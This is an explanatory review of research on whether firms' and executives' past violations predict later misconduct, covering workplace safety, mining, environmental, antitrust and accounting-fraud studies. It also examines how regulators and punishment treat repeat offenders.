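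The rate of renewed violations rose in the first few years, then stayed fairly level for the rest of the ten-year period. Among the financial advisers that Egan and colleagues studied, the risk of new misconduct instead fell steeply in the years after an offence. This difference may be partly because some safety rules are hard to follow, even for firms that want to comply. Violations recurred more often when OSHA had given plants longer to fix the original problem, which it does when the fix is difficult or expensive.

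More dangerous violations also recurred more often. On a hazard scale from 3 to 9, each extra point was associated with a 9% to 15% higher recurrence rate in most types of inspection. Inspectors may look harder for the worst hazards, so this doesn't necessarily mean that firms neglect them.

Plants with large fines for other violations in one inspection were no more likely than others to break the same rule again. The researchers had expected them to be, because such fines might indicate a general disregard for safety. In three of the six types of inspection, the plants with the largest fines for other violations had repeat-violation rates 24% to 80% lower than those with the smallest. The other three types showed no clear difference. Large fines may have pushed careless plants to improve, so this result doesn't rule out a link between safety culture and repeat violations.

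### The minority of firms that offend often

Other researchers count all of a firm's violations, whether or not they break the same rule. Hunter's 2023 study of English polluters, one of those that Kluin and colleagues review, covers 2,952 companies with 4,866 environmental violations between 2000 and 2016. Half of the violations were committed by 528 companies, or about 4.6 each. The other 2,424 companies had 2,424 violations between them, which suggests that more than four in five of the polluters had only one on record. Companies that were newer when they first offended were more likely to reoffend.

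Violations were also concentrated in a minority of 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors found 11,079 violations between 2007 and 2021, and the worst 11% of companies, with at least 40 violations each, committed about a third of them. A third study followed 3,385 large US companies from 1996 to 2013 and counted alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behaviour and environmental offences. Nearly 85% of the companies never or almost never offended, while 2.9% offended often.

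Some frequent offenders improved over time. One group of the Dutch chemical companies went from about 9.5 violations a year to 3, and the worst group of US companies also improved. Another Dutch group got worse, rising from 1 violation a year to 5.5. In a five-year study of Dutch inland shipping, a small minority of businesses had consistently high numbers of violations, but no group of individual ships did. This suggests that the problem was how some businesses ran their fleets, rather than a few badly maintained ships.

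In a 2009 study of OSHA violations, companies with more past violations than others also had more later ones, but the number of violations at the same companies fell over time. A long record can therefore help to identify the worse companies even while those companies are improving.

A rise in the number of a firm's violations does not show that they are becoming more serious. A 1997 study reviewed by Kluin and colleagues found that different factors predicted serious and non-serious environmental violations. If the two kinds have different causes, a firm may commit many of one kind and few of the other.

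### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known argument that small events predict serious ones is about accidents. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, the American safety expert Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

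Many people take Heinrich's triangle to mean that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes the triangle as a cornerstone of workplace safety and part of the reason that authorities require or encourage firms to report minor injuries. But this inference depends on small and large accidents having similar causes, as well as on the ratio of small accidents to large ones.

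The triangle also concerns accidents, not violations. A worker can trip when nobody has broken a rule, and a missing machine guard may never hurt anyone. So small violations may not predict deaths even if small accidents do.

Nobody can check how Heinrich arrived at the ratio, because the original data are no longer available. Several later researchers found some regular proportion between minor and major accidents, but a study of healthcare found no fixed ratio.

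Even a correct ratio would not show that sites with many small accidents are more dangerous. Suppose one factory has 58 minor injuries and no major ones, and another has two major injuries and no minor ones. Together they have 29 minor injuries for every major one, the ratio Heinrich claimed, but the factory with no minor injuries is more dangerous. Yorio and Moore point out that earlier ratios came from data that combined many workplaces, so it is unclear whether they apply to any single one.

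The most important criticism is that minor and catastrophic accidents often have different causes. The safety writer Fred Manuele argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from smaller accidents. A refinery could prevent every cut and sprain without making an explosion any less likely. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that ordinary injury rates do not effectively predict a site's risk of catastrophe, and advised regulators not to rely on them when choosing where to inspect.

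A narrower version of Heinrich's idea has better support. Bellamy (2015) studied 23,000 serious incidents and concluded that frequent, less severe accidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only when both involve the same type of hazard. For example, a harmless slip on a ladder may be a warning of a fatal fall, but not of a tank explosion.

### Do small accidents forecast deaths in mines?

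US mines offer a good test because their operators must report injuries and certain near misses to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Yorio and Moore studied 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether accidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each record covered one mine for one year, and 668 records included a death. That is roughly one in 300, estimated from how long the mines stayed active.

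Mines that had a death averaged 5.5 injuries with lost or restricted workdays in the year before it, compared with 0.5 at other mines. Most of this gap reflects the size of the mines. Per 100 full-time workers, the averages were 3.6 and 1.7, so the injury rate before a death was about twice the rate at other mines.

*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar test on 24,910 mines between 2006 and 2017, with 413 fatal events in that period. The table shows how much each additional accident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

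| Accident in the previous year | 2000–2012, unadjusted | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours worked and other accidents | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | No significant link |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other injury needing medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
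| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Most of the apparent link between minor and serious incidents disappears after adjusting for the size of the mine. In the earlier study, doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%, while each additional near miss raised them by 2%.

If each minor injury raises the odds of a death by 4%, as in the later study, ten of them raise the odds by about 48%. But because deaths are rare, this would only raise a mine's chance of one in a given year from, say, 1 in 300 to about 1 in 200.

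The two studies also differ on which injuries predict deaths, although they cover many of the same mines and years. Permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths only in the earlier study, and less severe injuries did so only in the later one. The methods may explain part of the difference. The later study tested each kind of accident separately, so its result for less severe injuries may partly reflect near misses at the same mines.

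Near misses predicted deaths in both studies, but the near misses that mines must report include roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, any of which could easily have killed someone. The link between these near misses and deaths therefore fits Bellamy's conclusion better than the idea that any small mishap is a warning.

Yorio and Moore also looked at how many workdays each mine lost to injuries. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost between 1 and 16 days in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that lost none. Mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds. Severe or numerous injuries therefore predicted deaths, but a few minor ones did not. Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several others, which may make the pattern look clearer than it is.

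Accident counts also depend on whether people report accidents. In the later study, reports of near misses were 67% higher in the year after a death, but injuries were not significantly more common. Yorio and colleagues think workers became more willing to report near misses. If so, a high number of reported near misses at a mine may reflect unusually honest reporting as well as unusual danger.

Yorio and colleagues cite studies of two other industries, construction and commercial aviation, which found that sites with fewer reported accidents had more deaths. Another study found that most US states with high rates of workplace deaths had low rates of other injuries. One explanation is that managers who demand very low injury numbers encourage people to hide accidents, so dangers build up unnoticed. A site with almost no reported injuries may be very safe or may have workers who are afraid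 to speak up.

### Do citations forecast injuries and spills?

It is harder to test whether citations predict injuries, because a citation can prompt a mine operator to fix the danger. If an inspector cites a mine for faulty brakes and the operator repairs them, the citation stays on record even though the brakes are now safe.

*Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) found that increases in enforcement predicted drops in reported injuries at mines, ranging from almost nothing to 18%. Citations can be associated with more injuries because dangerous mines tend to get more of them, but also with fewer because mines make repairs after being cited. The overall relationship depends on which effect is larger, so it can't show how dangerous the violations were.

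The same study suggests that the kind of citation may matter more than the number or the size of the fines. The researchers sorted violations by which part of safety management had failed, such as planning for hazards or checking for them. They also treated an inspector's finding of high negligence or reckless disregard as a sign that managers weren't committed to safety. These distinctions are more informative than a count, which treats a paperwork error the same as a decision to ignore a known hazard.

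Past violations can probably help forecast injuries when combined with other information. *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements* (Morantz, Glickman and colleagues, 2012) found that forecasts based on a mine's violations, past injuries and other features mostly did better than forecasts based on its recent injuries alone. This comparison does not isolate what the violations added.

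Researchers know less about which inspection findings point to serious future incidents. *Machine Learning Classification Models for More Effective Mine Safety Inspections* describes their understanding as limited.

Even violations that inspectors consider dangerous are rarely followed by a death. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) calls a violation "significant and substantial" if it is reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA offers details on ‘significant and substantial’ violations*, the agency assessed nearly 44,000 violations over one six-month period and classified more than 8,200 of them as significant and substantial. Mines had more than 2,200 injuries in the same period, including 14 deaths. That is almost 600 such violations for every death, and some of the deaths may have been unrelated to any of them.

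A clean inspection is also weak evidence that a firm is safe. In a 1984 study that Mendeloff and colleagues cite, a panel of inspectors reviewed accidents that had involved a violation and estimated the chance that an inspector would have noticed it the day before. The estimates were above 80% for missing machine guards but between 20% and 50% for most other violations. Many dangerous violations therefore never appear in a firm's record, even if an inspector visits at the right time.

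There is even less evidence on spills. Studies of environmental offending usually count further enforcement cases, not pollution. The closest evidence is a 2011 study of 28 offshore oil and gas installations, which Yorio and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper. It surveyed 2,188 workers about safety and also recorded incidents, focusing on oil and gas leaks, for a year before and a year after the survey. Earlier incidents predicted what workers thought of safety at their installation, and those views predicted later incidents. This fits the idea that lasting working conditions cause repeated leaks, but the study did not test whether citations also predict later incidents.

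### How regulators treat repeat violators

US regulators treat repeat violators more severely without waiting for proof that small violations lead to disasters. OSHA can classify a violation as "repeat", which carries a much higher maximum fine, if it has cited the employer for essentially the same thing within the past five years. Until 2008 the limit was three years. Mendeloff and colleagues' results support the longer period, since plants were about as likely to break the same rule again after five years as after three.

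Only 1.5% of OSHA's citations at manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2012 were for repeat violations. A separate category, "failure to abate", covers hazards that the employer never fixed. Two veteran OSHA administrators told the researchers that inspectors may cite these as repeat violations instead, because they then don't have to prove that the hazard was there all along. The categories therefore don't reliably show whether a firm ignored a citation or fixed the problem and later violated the rule again.

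OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program, which began in 2010, is for employers whose violations are grave and also willful, repeated or uncorrected. A long list of trivial violations is not enough to put an employer in the program. Employers in it face follow-up inspections, and OSHA may also inspect their other sites.

MSHA has more chances to notice a pattern because the law requires it to inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. If a mine shows a pattern of significant and substantial violations, the agency can issue a formal notice. If inspectors find another such violation within 90 days of the notice, they must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes the violation. Each further such violation brings another order, until a complete inspection of the mine finds none.

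Until 2013, MSHA warned mines that they might have a pattern of violations before it took further action. It warned 14 mines in 2010. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the rate of significant and substantial violations at these mines later fell by 38%, and the rate of lost-time injuries by 39%. We would expect this if the violations had been causing injuries, or if poor management had been causing both. But MSHA had chosen the mines when their records were especially bad, so some improvement was likely even without a warning.

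MSHA also carries out special "impact inspections", which began in earnest after the Upper Big Branch disaster in April 2010. ISHN reports that many past violations are one reason the agency chooses a mine. Others include frequent complaints from workers, accidents, and physical dangers such as poor ventilation or faulty roofs.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar system for air pollution. A plant that commits serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator" and face more inspections and larger fines until it resolves its outstanding violations. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer model how a plant's managers weigh the cost of better pollution controls against the fines and inspections they expect if they do nothing.

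Such a system can make sense even if small violations don't predict large ones. Suppose a plant has a leaking valve that would never cause a major accident. A small fine might cost less than the repair, so the managers would have little reason to fix it. If leaving the valve unrepaired could turn the plant into a high priority violator, the repair may become the cheaper choice.

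## Does punishment stop firms from offending again?

Heavier fines for repeat violators make sense only if firms respond to punishment. If they do, a firm's record becomes harder to interpret. A past violation suggests that the firm is inclined to break rules, but the penalty may have forced it to reform, so a punished firm could now be safer than one that was never caught.

Some of the longest-running evidence comes from antitrust law, which bans practices such as price-fixing. In 1992, Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper studied 38 corporations charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. Firms seemed less likely to reoffend after a guilty verdict, and after such violations became felonies instead of misdemeanours. But these results were not robust, and the characteristics of a firm's industry had a much stronger effect than the risk or severity of punishment. Industry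 conditions that make price-fixing attractive will probably persist after one firm is fined.

### Do firms fix only what inspectors find?

When OSHA cites a firm for a safety violation, the firm has to correct that hazard. Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, tested whether firms also improve safety in general. They studied 2,965 listed US manufacturers between 2000 and 2014.

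Each additional past violation by a firm was associated with about 7% fewer official "repeat" violations of the same rule, but about 3% more violations of other rules. Because official repeat violations are rare, this amounts to roughly 12 extra violations of other rules for every repeat violation avoided. Overall, violations were 2% higher.

Fan and colleagues conclude that many firms fix the cited problem without looking for others. But their main analysis compares different firms, so it could miss improvement by firms that still have more violations than their competitors. Some violations counted under other rules may also have been repeats that OSHA did not label as such.

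The size of the fine seemed to matter, because past violations were a weaker predictor of later ones at firms that had paid larger fines. The average fine was only about $1,700, which may be much less than it costs to search a factory for other hazards. The researchers estimate that the average would have to exceed $10,828 before firms with more past violations had fewer later ones. That figure is uncertain because probably few firms in the sample had paid that much.

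Firms certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary safety standard that requires regular outside audits, also did better. Among these firms, a longer record was associated with slightly fewer later violations. The audits may have helped, but firms that volunteer for them may already care more about safety.

### Sanctions for accounting fraud in China

*Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment* (Wang, Ashton and Jaafar, 2023) covers 1,010 sanction decisions against 687 Chinese listed companies between 2007 and 2019. The securities regulator punishes the worst frauds with fines and formal warnings. Its regional offices handle moderately severe cases, often by ordering the firm to correct its conduct. The stock exchanges handle the mildest cases, mainly through public criticism or condemnation.

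The study concludes that fines and formal warnings reduce repeat fraud the most, that correction orders and similar measures also reduce it, and that censure by an exchange increases it. But its main analysis seems to compare the sanctions in repeat cases with those in first cases, which shows how regulators treat repeat offenders. It doesn't seem to follow firms after each sanction, so it doesn't show whether the sanctions reduce repeat fraud.

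The estimate for fines and warnings is also implausible. It is so large that these sanctions should almost never appear in repeat cases, but regulators used them in 32% of repeat cases and only 20% of first cases.

The table uses the study's counts to show how many firms received another sanction for accounting fraud after each type of first sanction. Firms that received more than one type at once appear in more than one row.

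| First sanction | Firms | Sanctioned again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| Correction order | 355 | 125 | 35% |
| Letter of warning | 71 | 16 | 23% |
| Criticism or condemnation by an exchange | 98 | 44 | 45% |
| All firms | 687 | 223 | 32% |

Fined firms were about as likely as the average firm to receive another sanction. Fines may still have helped, since these firms had committed the worst frauds and might otherwise have reoffended more. The maximum fine for most of the period was only about $87,000, so the result provides little evidence about large fines.

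Firms censured by an exchange had the highest rate of reoffending, although their first offences were supposedly the mildest. This suggests that a minor first offence does not predict good behaviour later. But firms sanctioned early in the period had more time to reoffend, and the table does not adjust for that.

### Guilty pleas and prosecution agreements

US prosecutors usually settle a criminal case against a company through either a guilty plea, which results in a conviction, or a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. Under an agreement, the company avoids conviction by paying a penalty and usually promising reforms, sometimes under an independent monitor. Critics consider these agreements too lenient, while the Justice Department has claimed that they transform corporate culture.

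*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) covers 127 agreements and 85 guilty pleas by US public companies. The table shows how many percentage points the yearly probability of each kind of misconduct changed by after a company's first settlement. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Type of misconduct | Agreement, all crimes | Guilty plea, all crimes | Agreement, financial crimes | Guilty plea, financial crimes |
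|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that led to federal prosecution | −14 | +2* | −18 | −21* |
| Misreporting that led to an SEC release | −8 | 0* | −10 | +8* |
| Regulatory violation | +7 | 0* | +9 | +15 |

Across all crimes, companies that signed agreements committed fewer new federal crimes and less accounting misconduct, but more regulatory violations. Shirley suggests the required reforms may deter serious misconduct without reducing lesser violations. If so, a company's minor violations could increase while its risk of a serious one falls.

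Agreements may not work better than guilty pleas. Across all crimes, the difference between the two is statistically significant only for federal crimes, and even that difference may come from the kinds of crime involved. Every company in the study had committed a crime before its first settlement, so some decline afterwards was almost inevitable. The decline looks larger if the original crime lasted longer, since a six-year bribery scheme adds six criminal years to the "before" period and a single oil spill adds one. About 73% of the agreements concerned financial crimes such as bribery, compared with 21% of the guilty pleas. Among financial crimes alone, federal crime declined by similar amounts after agreements and guilty pleas, although the study included only 18 such pleas.

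Prosecutors also don't choose between the two at random. They may offer agreements to companies that already seem likely to reform.

Monitors may reduce violations only while they are present. Shirley cites a 2023 study in which Gallo, Lynch and Tomy found that companies had fewer regulatory violations under a monitor but more after the monitor left. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about assuming that a company's improvement under supervision will last.

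*Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, identified 38 corporations that faced new federal criminal cases after an agreement, and 24 of them received another agreement. These cases show that agreements don't always prevent new crimes, but they don't show whether convictions would have prevented more.

### Are fines too small for large firms?

The US government doesn't measure how much corporate crime there is, so it is hard to tell whether punishment deters firms in general. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) used three indirect measures: banks' reports of suspicious transactions involving insiders, consumers' complaints about financial companies, and whistleblowers' tips to the SEC. All three rose during the 2010s, while prosecutors brought fewer cases against companies and charged fewer individuals.

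The researchers acknowledge that people may have become more willing to report misconduct. Whistleblowers, for example, can earn up to 30% of what the SEC recovers in large cases. Greater familiarity with the complaints system is probably not the whole explanation, because complaints about mortgages fell after 2016 while other complaints kept rising. But mortgage complaints could also have fallen because fewer people were falling behind on their mortgages.

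Lund and Sarin also looked at 272 public companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. Of these, 51 (about 19%) were repeat offenders. Their fines averaged $256 million, compared with $122 million for one-time offenders. But the repeat offenders were much larger companies, and their fines averaged only 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders. Relative to the company's size, fines were also smaller for later offences than for first ones.

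In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to helping launder money for drug cartels and paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. It later made two more such agreements, paying about $110 million over currency trading fraud and $192 million for helping American clients evade taxes.

The researchers suggest that large companies reoffend partly because they can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Their figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Large companies also have more people who might commit a crime, and prosecutors may prefer famous targets. A few very small companies could also account for much of the gap in fines relative to assets. If nine companies pay 1% of their assets and a tenth pays 160%, the average is almost 17%. If the tenth company then goes out of business, it can't reoffend, but that doesn't show that the fine reformed it.

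Fines may also fail to deter because shareholders pay them, while the people who committed the crime often escape punishment. Only 34% of the prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014 came with charges against individuals. Lund and Sarin therefore want prosecutors to pursue executives who enable crimes. Raghunandan found that wage theft became more common after courts reduced executives' personal liability, which supports the idea that personal risk deters executives.

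### Does a second admission cost less?

Investors can also punish a company by selling its shares. In the working paper *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010) compared companies that restated their accounts once with similar companies that did so several times. Share prices fell about 5.3% relative to the market in the four days around the announcement of a first restatement, but only about 2% for later ones. A gap of 3.6 percentage points remained after adjusting for the seriousness of the restatement and other differences.

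Moore and colleagues argue that the first admission stigmatises a company, so investors expect less of it and react less to the next admission. The stigma could then weaken the deterrent against offending again, because an executive deciding whether to admit a second problem, or risk causing one, would have less to lose.

But the second fall may be smaller because investors expected more bad news after the first restatement and had already lowered the share price, not because they are lenient. A company that restates twice still suffers both falls. Only about 9% of the restatements in the sample involved fraud, so the results mostly concern less serious problems. The study measured share prices, not whether the smaller penalty led any company to misreport again.

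Replacing the chief executive with an outsider seemed to soften the reaction. When a company had appointed an outsider that year or the year before, its share price fell by 4.8 percentage points less than if it had kept the same chief executive. Appointing an insider made no clear difference. The researchers expected an outsider to help more after a second restatement than after a first, but there were only 23 later restatements with a new outsider in charge, too few to tell.

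Investors may see a chief executive hired from outside as a sign of real change, or may blame the old problems on the one who left. Neither reaction shows that the company will behave better, because it could regain investors' trust this way while keeping the sales targets or weak controls that caused the trouble.

### What if a lapse brought no penalty?

Studies of repeat offenders usually begin with firms that an authority has already punished. Prior punishment is part of the official definition of a repeat offender in US antitrust law. *99 Antitrust Problems*, a review by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that the Justice Department starts counting repeat offences from an event such as release from custody. Researchers use a broader term, "serial collusion", that includes firms whose first offence nobody identified or penalised.

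If a lapse brought no penalty, outsiders have less reason to think that the firm has fixed the cause, because no inspector has checked the repair and no monitor has examined the firm's controls. Some of the best evidence that this matters comes from Honigsberg and Jacob, who found that financial advisers who got a complaint deleted by luck later faced more new allegations. All else being equal, a firm is therefore probably more likely to repeat an unpunished lapse than a punished one.

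But an unpunished lapse is weaker evidence about how the firm will act when breaking a rule is expensive. A manufacturer that ignores a rule with a $1,700 fine may carefully follow one with a $10 million fine. Its record better predicts whether it will follow other rules that nobody enforces, especially if following them costs about as much.

The reason a firm was not penalised also matters. If a regulator investigated and found no violation, the allegation may have been wrong. If no authority had the power to punish the firm, the lack of a penalty is no evidence of how serious the lapse was, and what the firm did next is more informative. Admitting the lapse and fixing its cause without being forced to is better evidence of lasting reform than good behaviour under a monitor who will soon leave.

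## Does the cause lie in the person or in the organisation?

After a scandal, a company can remove the people responsible or change how it works. Management researchers have long debated whether misconduct is due more to "bad apples", people inclined to break rules wherever they work, or to "bad barrels", organisations whose targets, rewards and habits can lead ordinary people to break rules.

The answer affects whether outsiders should attach a bad record to a person, who may change employers, or to a firm, which may change leaders.

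### What surveys and experiments have found

An early experiment, *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels* (Treviño and Youngblood, 1990), tested both ideas together. Participants worked through a manager's in-tray, and the researchers varied whether participants saw other people rewarded or punished. Personal differences, including how participants reasoned about moral questions and how far they believed they controlled what happened to them, directly affected their decisions.

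In 2010, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño published a meta-analysis of 136 studies. To bad apples (people) and bad barrels (organisations), they added "bad cases", meaning features of the decision itself, such as how much harm it would do. They concluded that unethical choices have several causes at once, and that researchers should study the different kinds together.

*Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) reviewed this research and later work. Across the 136 studies, unethical behaviour correlated moderately with Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical about others and manipulate them. By the usual convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3. If half of a workforce scored high on the trait and half behaved unethically, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that 65% of the high scorers behaved unethically, compared with 35% of the low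 scorers.

Later meta-analyses had similar results. One of 245 studies found moderate links between bad behaviour at work and both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the links were stronger for people in authority. Another, of 137 studies, found a moderate link between such behaviour and greed.

These figures probably overstate the importance of character, because Barends and colleagues included only studies that found medium or large effects. They also left out research on corruption and on crimes such as stealing, so the results mostly concern misconduct less serious than accounting fraud. They used 14 earlier reviews and graded only four of them as strong or moderately strong evidence.

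Much of the underlying research consists of surveys, and in many studies people reported what they would do rather than what they had done. Their answers about organisations can also mislead, since an employee who cheats may describe the workplace as unethical because that makes the cheating easier to excuse.

Some of the better experiments suggest that misconduct depends on the combination of character and circumstances. In two randomised studies, impulsive people were more willing to go along with a supervisor's request to do something wrong. An impulsive employee might therefore behave well for years, then badly under a new manager who makes such requests. Another set of studies found that people at risk of exclusion from their work group were more likely to act unethically on the organisation's behalf, but only if belonging to the group mattered to them.

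### Chief executives who ran more than one company

Researchers can try to separate a person's influence from the firm's by following executives who change jobs. Kedia and colleagues did this with 298 chief executives who had led more than one large US company, staying at least three years at each.

The model gives each chief executive a baseline risk of publishing false accounts, which is the same at every company that person led. It tests whether a company's record of regulatory violations still predicts false accounts once that risk is included. Suppose the same person runs two companies, one with a bad record and the other with a clean record. If only the company with the bad record publishes false accounts, the leader's fixed character can't explain the difference. If both publish them more often than their records and finances would suggest, the leader is a more likely cause.

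The table uses the study's coefficients to show how many times higher the odds of false accounts are at a company with a very bad record (an index of 20 out of 40) than at one with a clean record.

| Sign of false accounts | All companies | Companies whose leaders moved, with personal baselines | Did leaders differ by more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 1.5 | 3.0 | No |
| Restatement of overstated profit | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | Yes |
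| SEC enforcement | 2.1 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Shareholder class action | 1.6 | 1.3 (marginally significant) | Yes |

Both the leader and the company seem to matter. The company's record still predicted three of the four outcomes, and for SEC enforcement the link was no weaker than among companies in general. Chief executives differed significantly on every outcome except restatements of all kinds, many of which correct honest mistakes. This fits the idea that leaders influence deliberate misreporting more than errors.

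However, the evidence for the leader's role is weaker than it looks. Kedia and colleagues tested the differences between 298 chief executives with a statistic that would average almost 300 if those differences were due to chance. They report values between 32 and 67 as significant, which is possible only if each test covered a few dozen chief executives at most. Most of the 298 may have dropped out because this kind of model can't estimate a baseline for someone whose companies never misreported.

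There were also few serious cases. If SEC enforcement was as common in this group as at other large companies in the study, it affected only about 44 of the 3,521 yearly records. The group's size is uncertain, because the text gives 5,769 yearly records and the table gives no more than 3,708. The larger number is also the count of restatement years in the full sample, so it may be a copying error.

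A high baseline doesn't prove that the leader was to blame either, because a run of false accounts tends to fall under one chief executive. If a company's finance department misreported for three years and deceived everyone, including the chief executive, that executive could still have a high baseline, even if the next company they led had honest accounts. It would be more convincing to show that misreporting at an executive's first company predicted misreporting at the second.

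The sample also includes only people who have run two large companies. A chief executive caught in a major fraud rarely gets another such job, so the sample probably leaves out many of the worst offenders. That would tend to make leaders look less important than they are.

### How an organisation might change its people

Kedia and colleagues describe earlier work by Ashforth and Anand on how newcomers learn corrupt habits. The organisation first draws them in, then they make small compromises, and repeated compromises eventually change their attitudes. If this is right, a firm can keep its habits after everyone who started them has left.

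Outside pressure can also change an organisation. Two of the same researchers, working with Zhou, studied the credit-rating agency Moody's and argued that stock-market pressure changed its culture after it became a public company, shifting its priorities from accurate ratings towards market share and profit. A change in the owners' demands explains this better than a sudden influx of dishonest analysts.

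Formal safeguards are a poor guide to whether a company has such a culture. *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* points out that companies such as Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing had well-funded compliance programmes and ethics codes before their scandals. Kedia and colleagues cite a 1987 study of 212 companies' ethics codes, which found little or no link between the codes and illegal behaviour. In their own data, four measures of governance, including admitted weaknesses in financial controls, did not predict shareholder class actions. The company's record of violations still predicted them in three of the four models, though only marginally in one of those three.

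*Bank safety culture, risk taking and misconduct* tried to measure culture more directly. Banks with a culture of growth and risk-taking were more likely to face enforcement actions, and banks with a culture of safety were less likely to. To test whether culture was the cause, the study used differences in culture between US states, on the assumption that a state's culture influences its banks but a bank's misconduct can't have created the state's culture.

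This test works only if the state's culture affects misconduct solely through the bank's culture. That is doubtful because local attitudes could also influence regulators, customers and the character of the people a bank hires.

In *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2018) found that a company was more likely to commit financial misconduct when its neighbours did, and that local waves of financial misconduct coincided with waves of other corruption, such as political fraud. They attribute the pattern to companies influencing each other, not to regional differences in enforcement. The effect was stronger between companies of similar size and between chief executives of similar age, who are perhaps more likely to know each other or compare themselves with each other.

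The influences on an executive's conduct may therefore extend beyond the firm. If executives get their standards partly from other executives in the same city, a board that hires a local replacement may get someone with much the same standards.

### When people and firms choose each other

As with financial advisers, rule-breakers and tolerant firms may seek each other out. Suppose two brokerages have 100 employees each, and 20 of the 200 people would cheat customers wherever they worked. If the firms hired at random, each would have about ten cheats. But if one firm asked few questions about applicants' pasts, it might end up with 16 and the other with four, even though neither firm had changed anyone's behaviour.

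Liu looked for both selection and influence in *Corruption culture and corporate misconduct* (2016). Liu estimated a company's general attitude towards opportunistic behaviour from the cultural backgrounds of its key insiders. Companies that scored high on this measure of "corruption culture" were more likely to manage their earnings, commit accounting fraud and backdate options. Their insiders were also more likely to trade opportunistically in company shares.

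The study found evidence that a company's culture both affects who joins and directly influences how individuals behave. But the measure describes a company's people, not its rules or customs, so a high score might reflect either a corrupt organisation or a group of individuals with similar attitudes. Cultural background is also a very indirect guide to anyone's honesty, and judging a particular executive by it would be unfair and unreliable.

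Selection could also explain why a company seems to change with its leader. *Set in Stone* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that corporate culture is persistent, and that chief executives matter because companies select them, not because they impose a personal style. It cites a 2013 study by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, in which companies tended to carry on much as before when a chief executive left because of an outside event, such as illness. Large policy changes followed only other kinds of turnover. When a board replaces a leader to change direction, the board may deserve much of the credit or blame for what follows.

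These findings concern company policy and culture, but the same problem affects research on misconduct. Biggerstaff and colleagues found more signs of managed earnings after companies hired outside leaders who had probably backdated options. The new leaders may have brought their habits with them, or the boards may have wanted someone aggressive. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their evidence on chief executives who changed companies, since a company that tolerates violations may prefer to hire from another that does.

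A firm may be able to improve faster if its misconduct comes from influence rather than selection. Suppose the brokerage with 16 cheats gets an honest chief executive who starts checking applicants properly, so that only one in ten new employees is a cheat. If 17% of the staff leave each year, about the rate that Gelman and Shoham found among financial advisers, nearly half of the original employees will still be there after four years. If cheats are no more likely to leave than anyone else, their number will have fallen only from 16 to about 13. If the old managers had instead been pressing honest people to cheat, removing that pressure could help within months.

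If firms differ only in the people they attract and hire, an insurer who knew every employee's true inclinations would learn nothing more from the firm's past. If firms also influence people, the firm's past would still help to predict how newcomers with clean records will behave. The best evidence of influence comes from mergers of advisory firms, where advisers became more likely to commit misconduct after joining colleagues they had not chosen.

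### Why a leader's record may not predict colleagues' fraud

Davidson and colleagues found that a chief executive's legal record predicted fraud by that executive but not by other insiders. This need not conflict with the evidence that organisations matter, because a personal record and a company's record measure different things. A speeding conviction reflects what one person did outside work, and colleagues may never hear about it. A company's record reflects what many employees did, and the chief executive may not have known about most of the violations in it.

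Leaders can also weaken a company's standards without breaking the law. In Davidson and colleagues' sample, fraud by other insiders was linked to the chief executive's luxury purchases, not to convictions. The personal baselines in the study of executives who moved would capture this influence as well as dishonesty, because they cover anything about a leader that stays the same from one company to the next, including an honest preference for fast growth or a habit of hiring weak finance directors.

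The type of offence probably matters too. A chief executive can falsify a company's accounts with the help of one or two people at head office, even if everyone else is honest. Hundreds of safety violations at dozens of factories usually happen only if many managers cut corners or nobody checks. A leader's personal record should therefore better predict offences that the leader can commit almost alone, and the company's record should better predict those that depend on many people.

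## How much of the link comes from closer scrutiny of known offenders?

Researchers can compare a person's or company's record only with later violations that somebody discovered. If regulators, customers and journalists watch known offenders more closely, they will find more violations among them, even if those offenders behave no worse than anyone else.

### How a record can seem to matter when it doesn't

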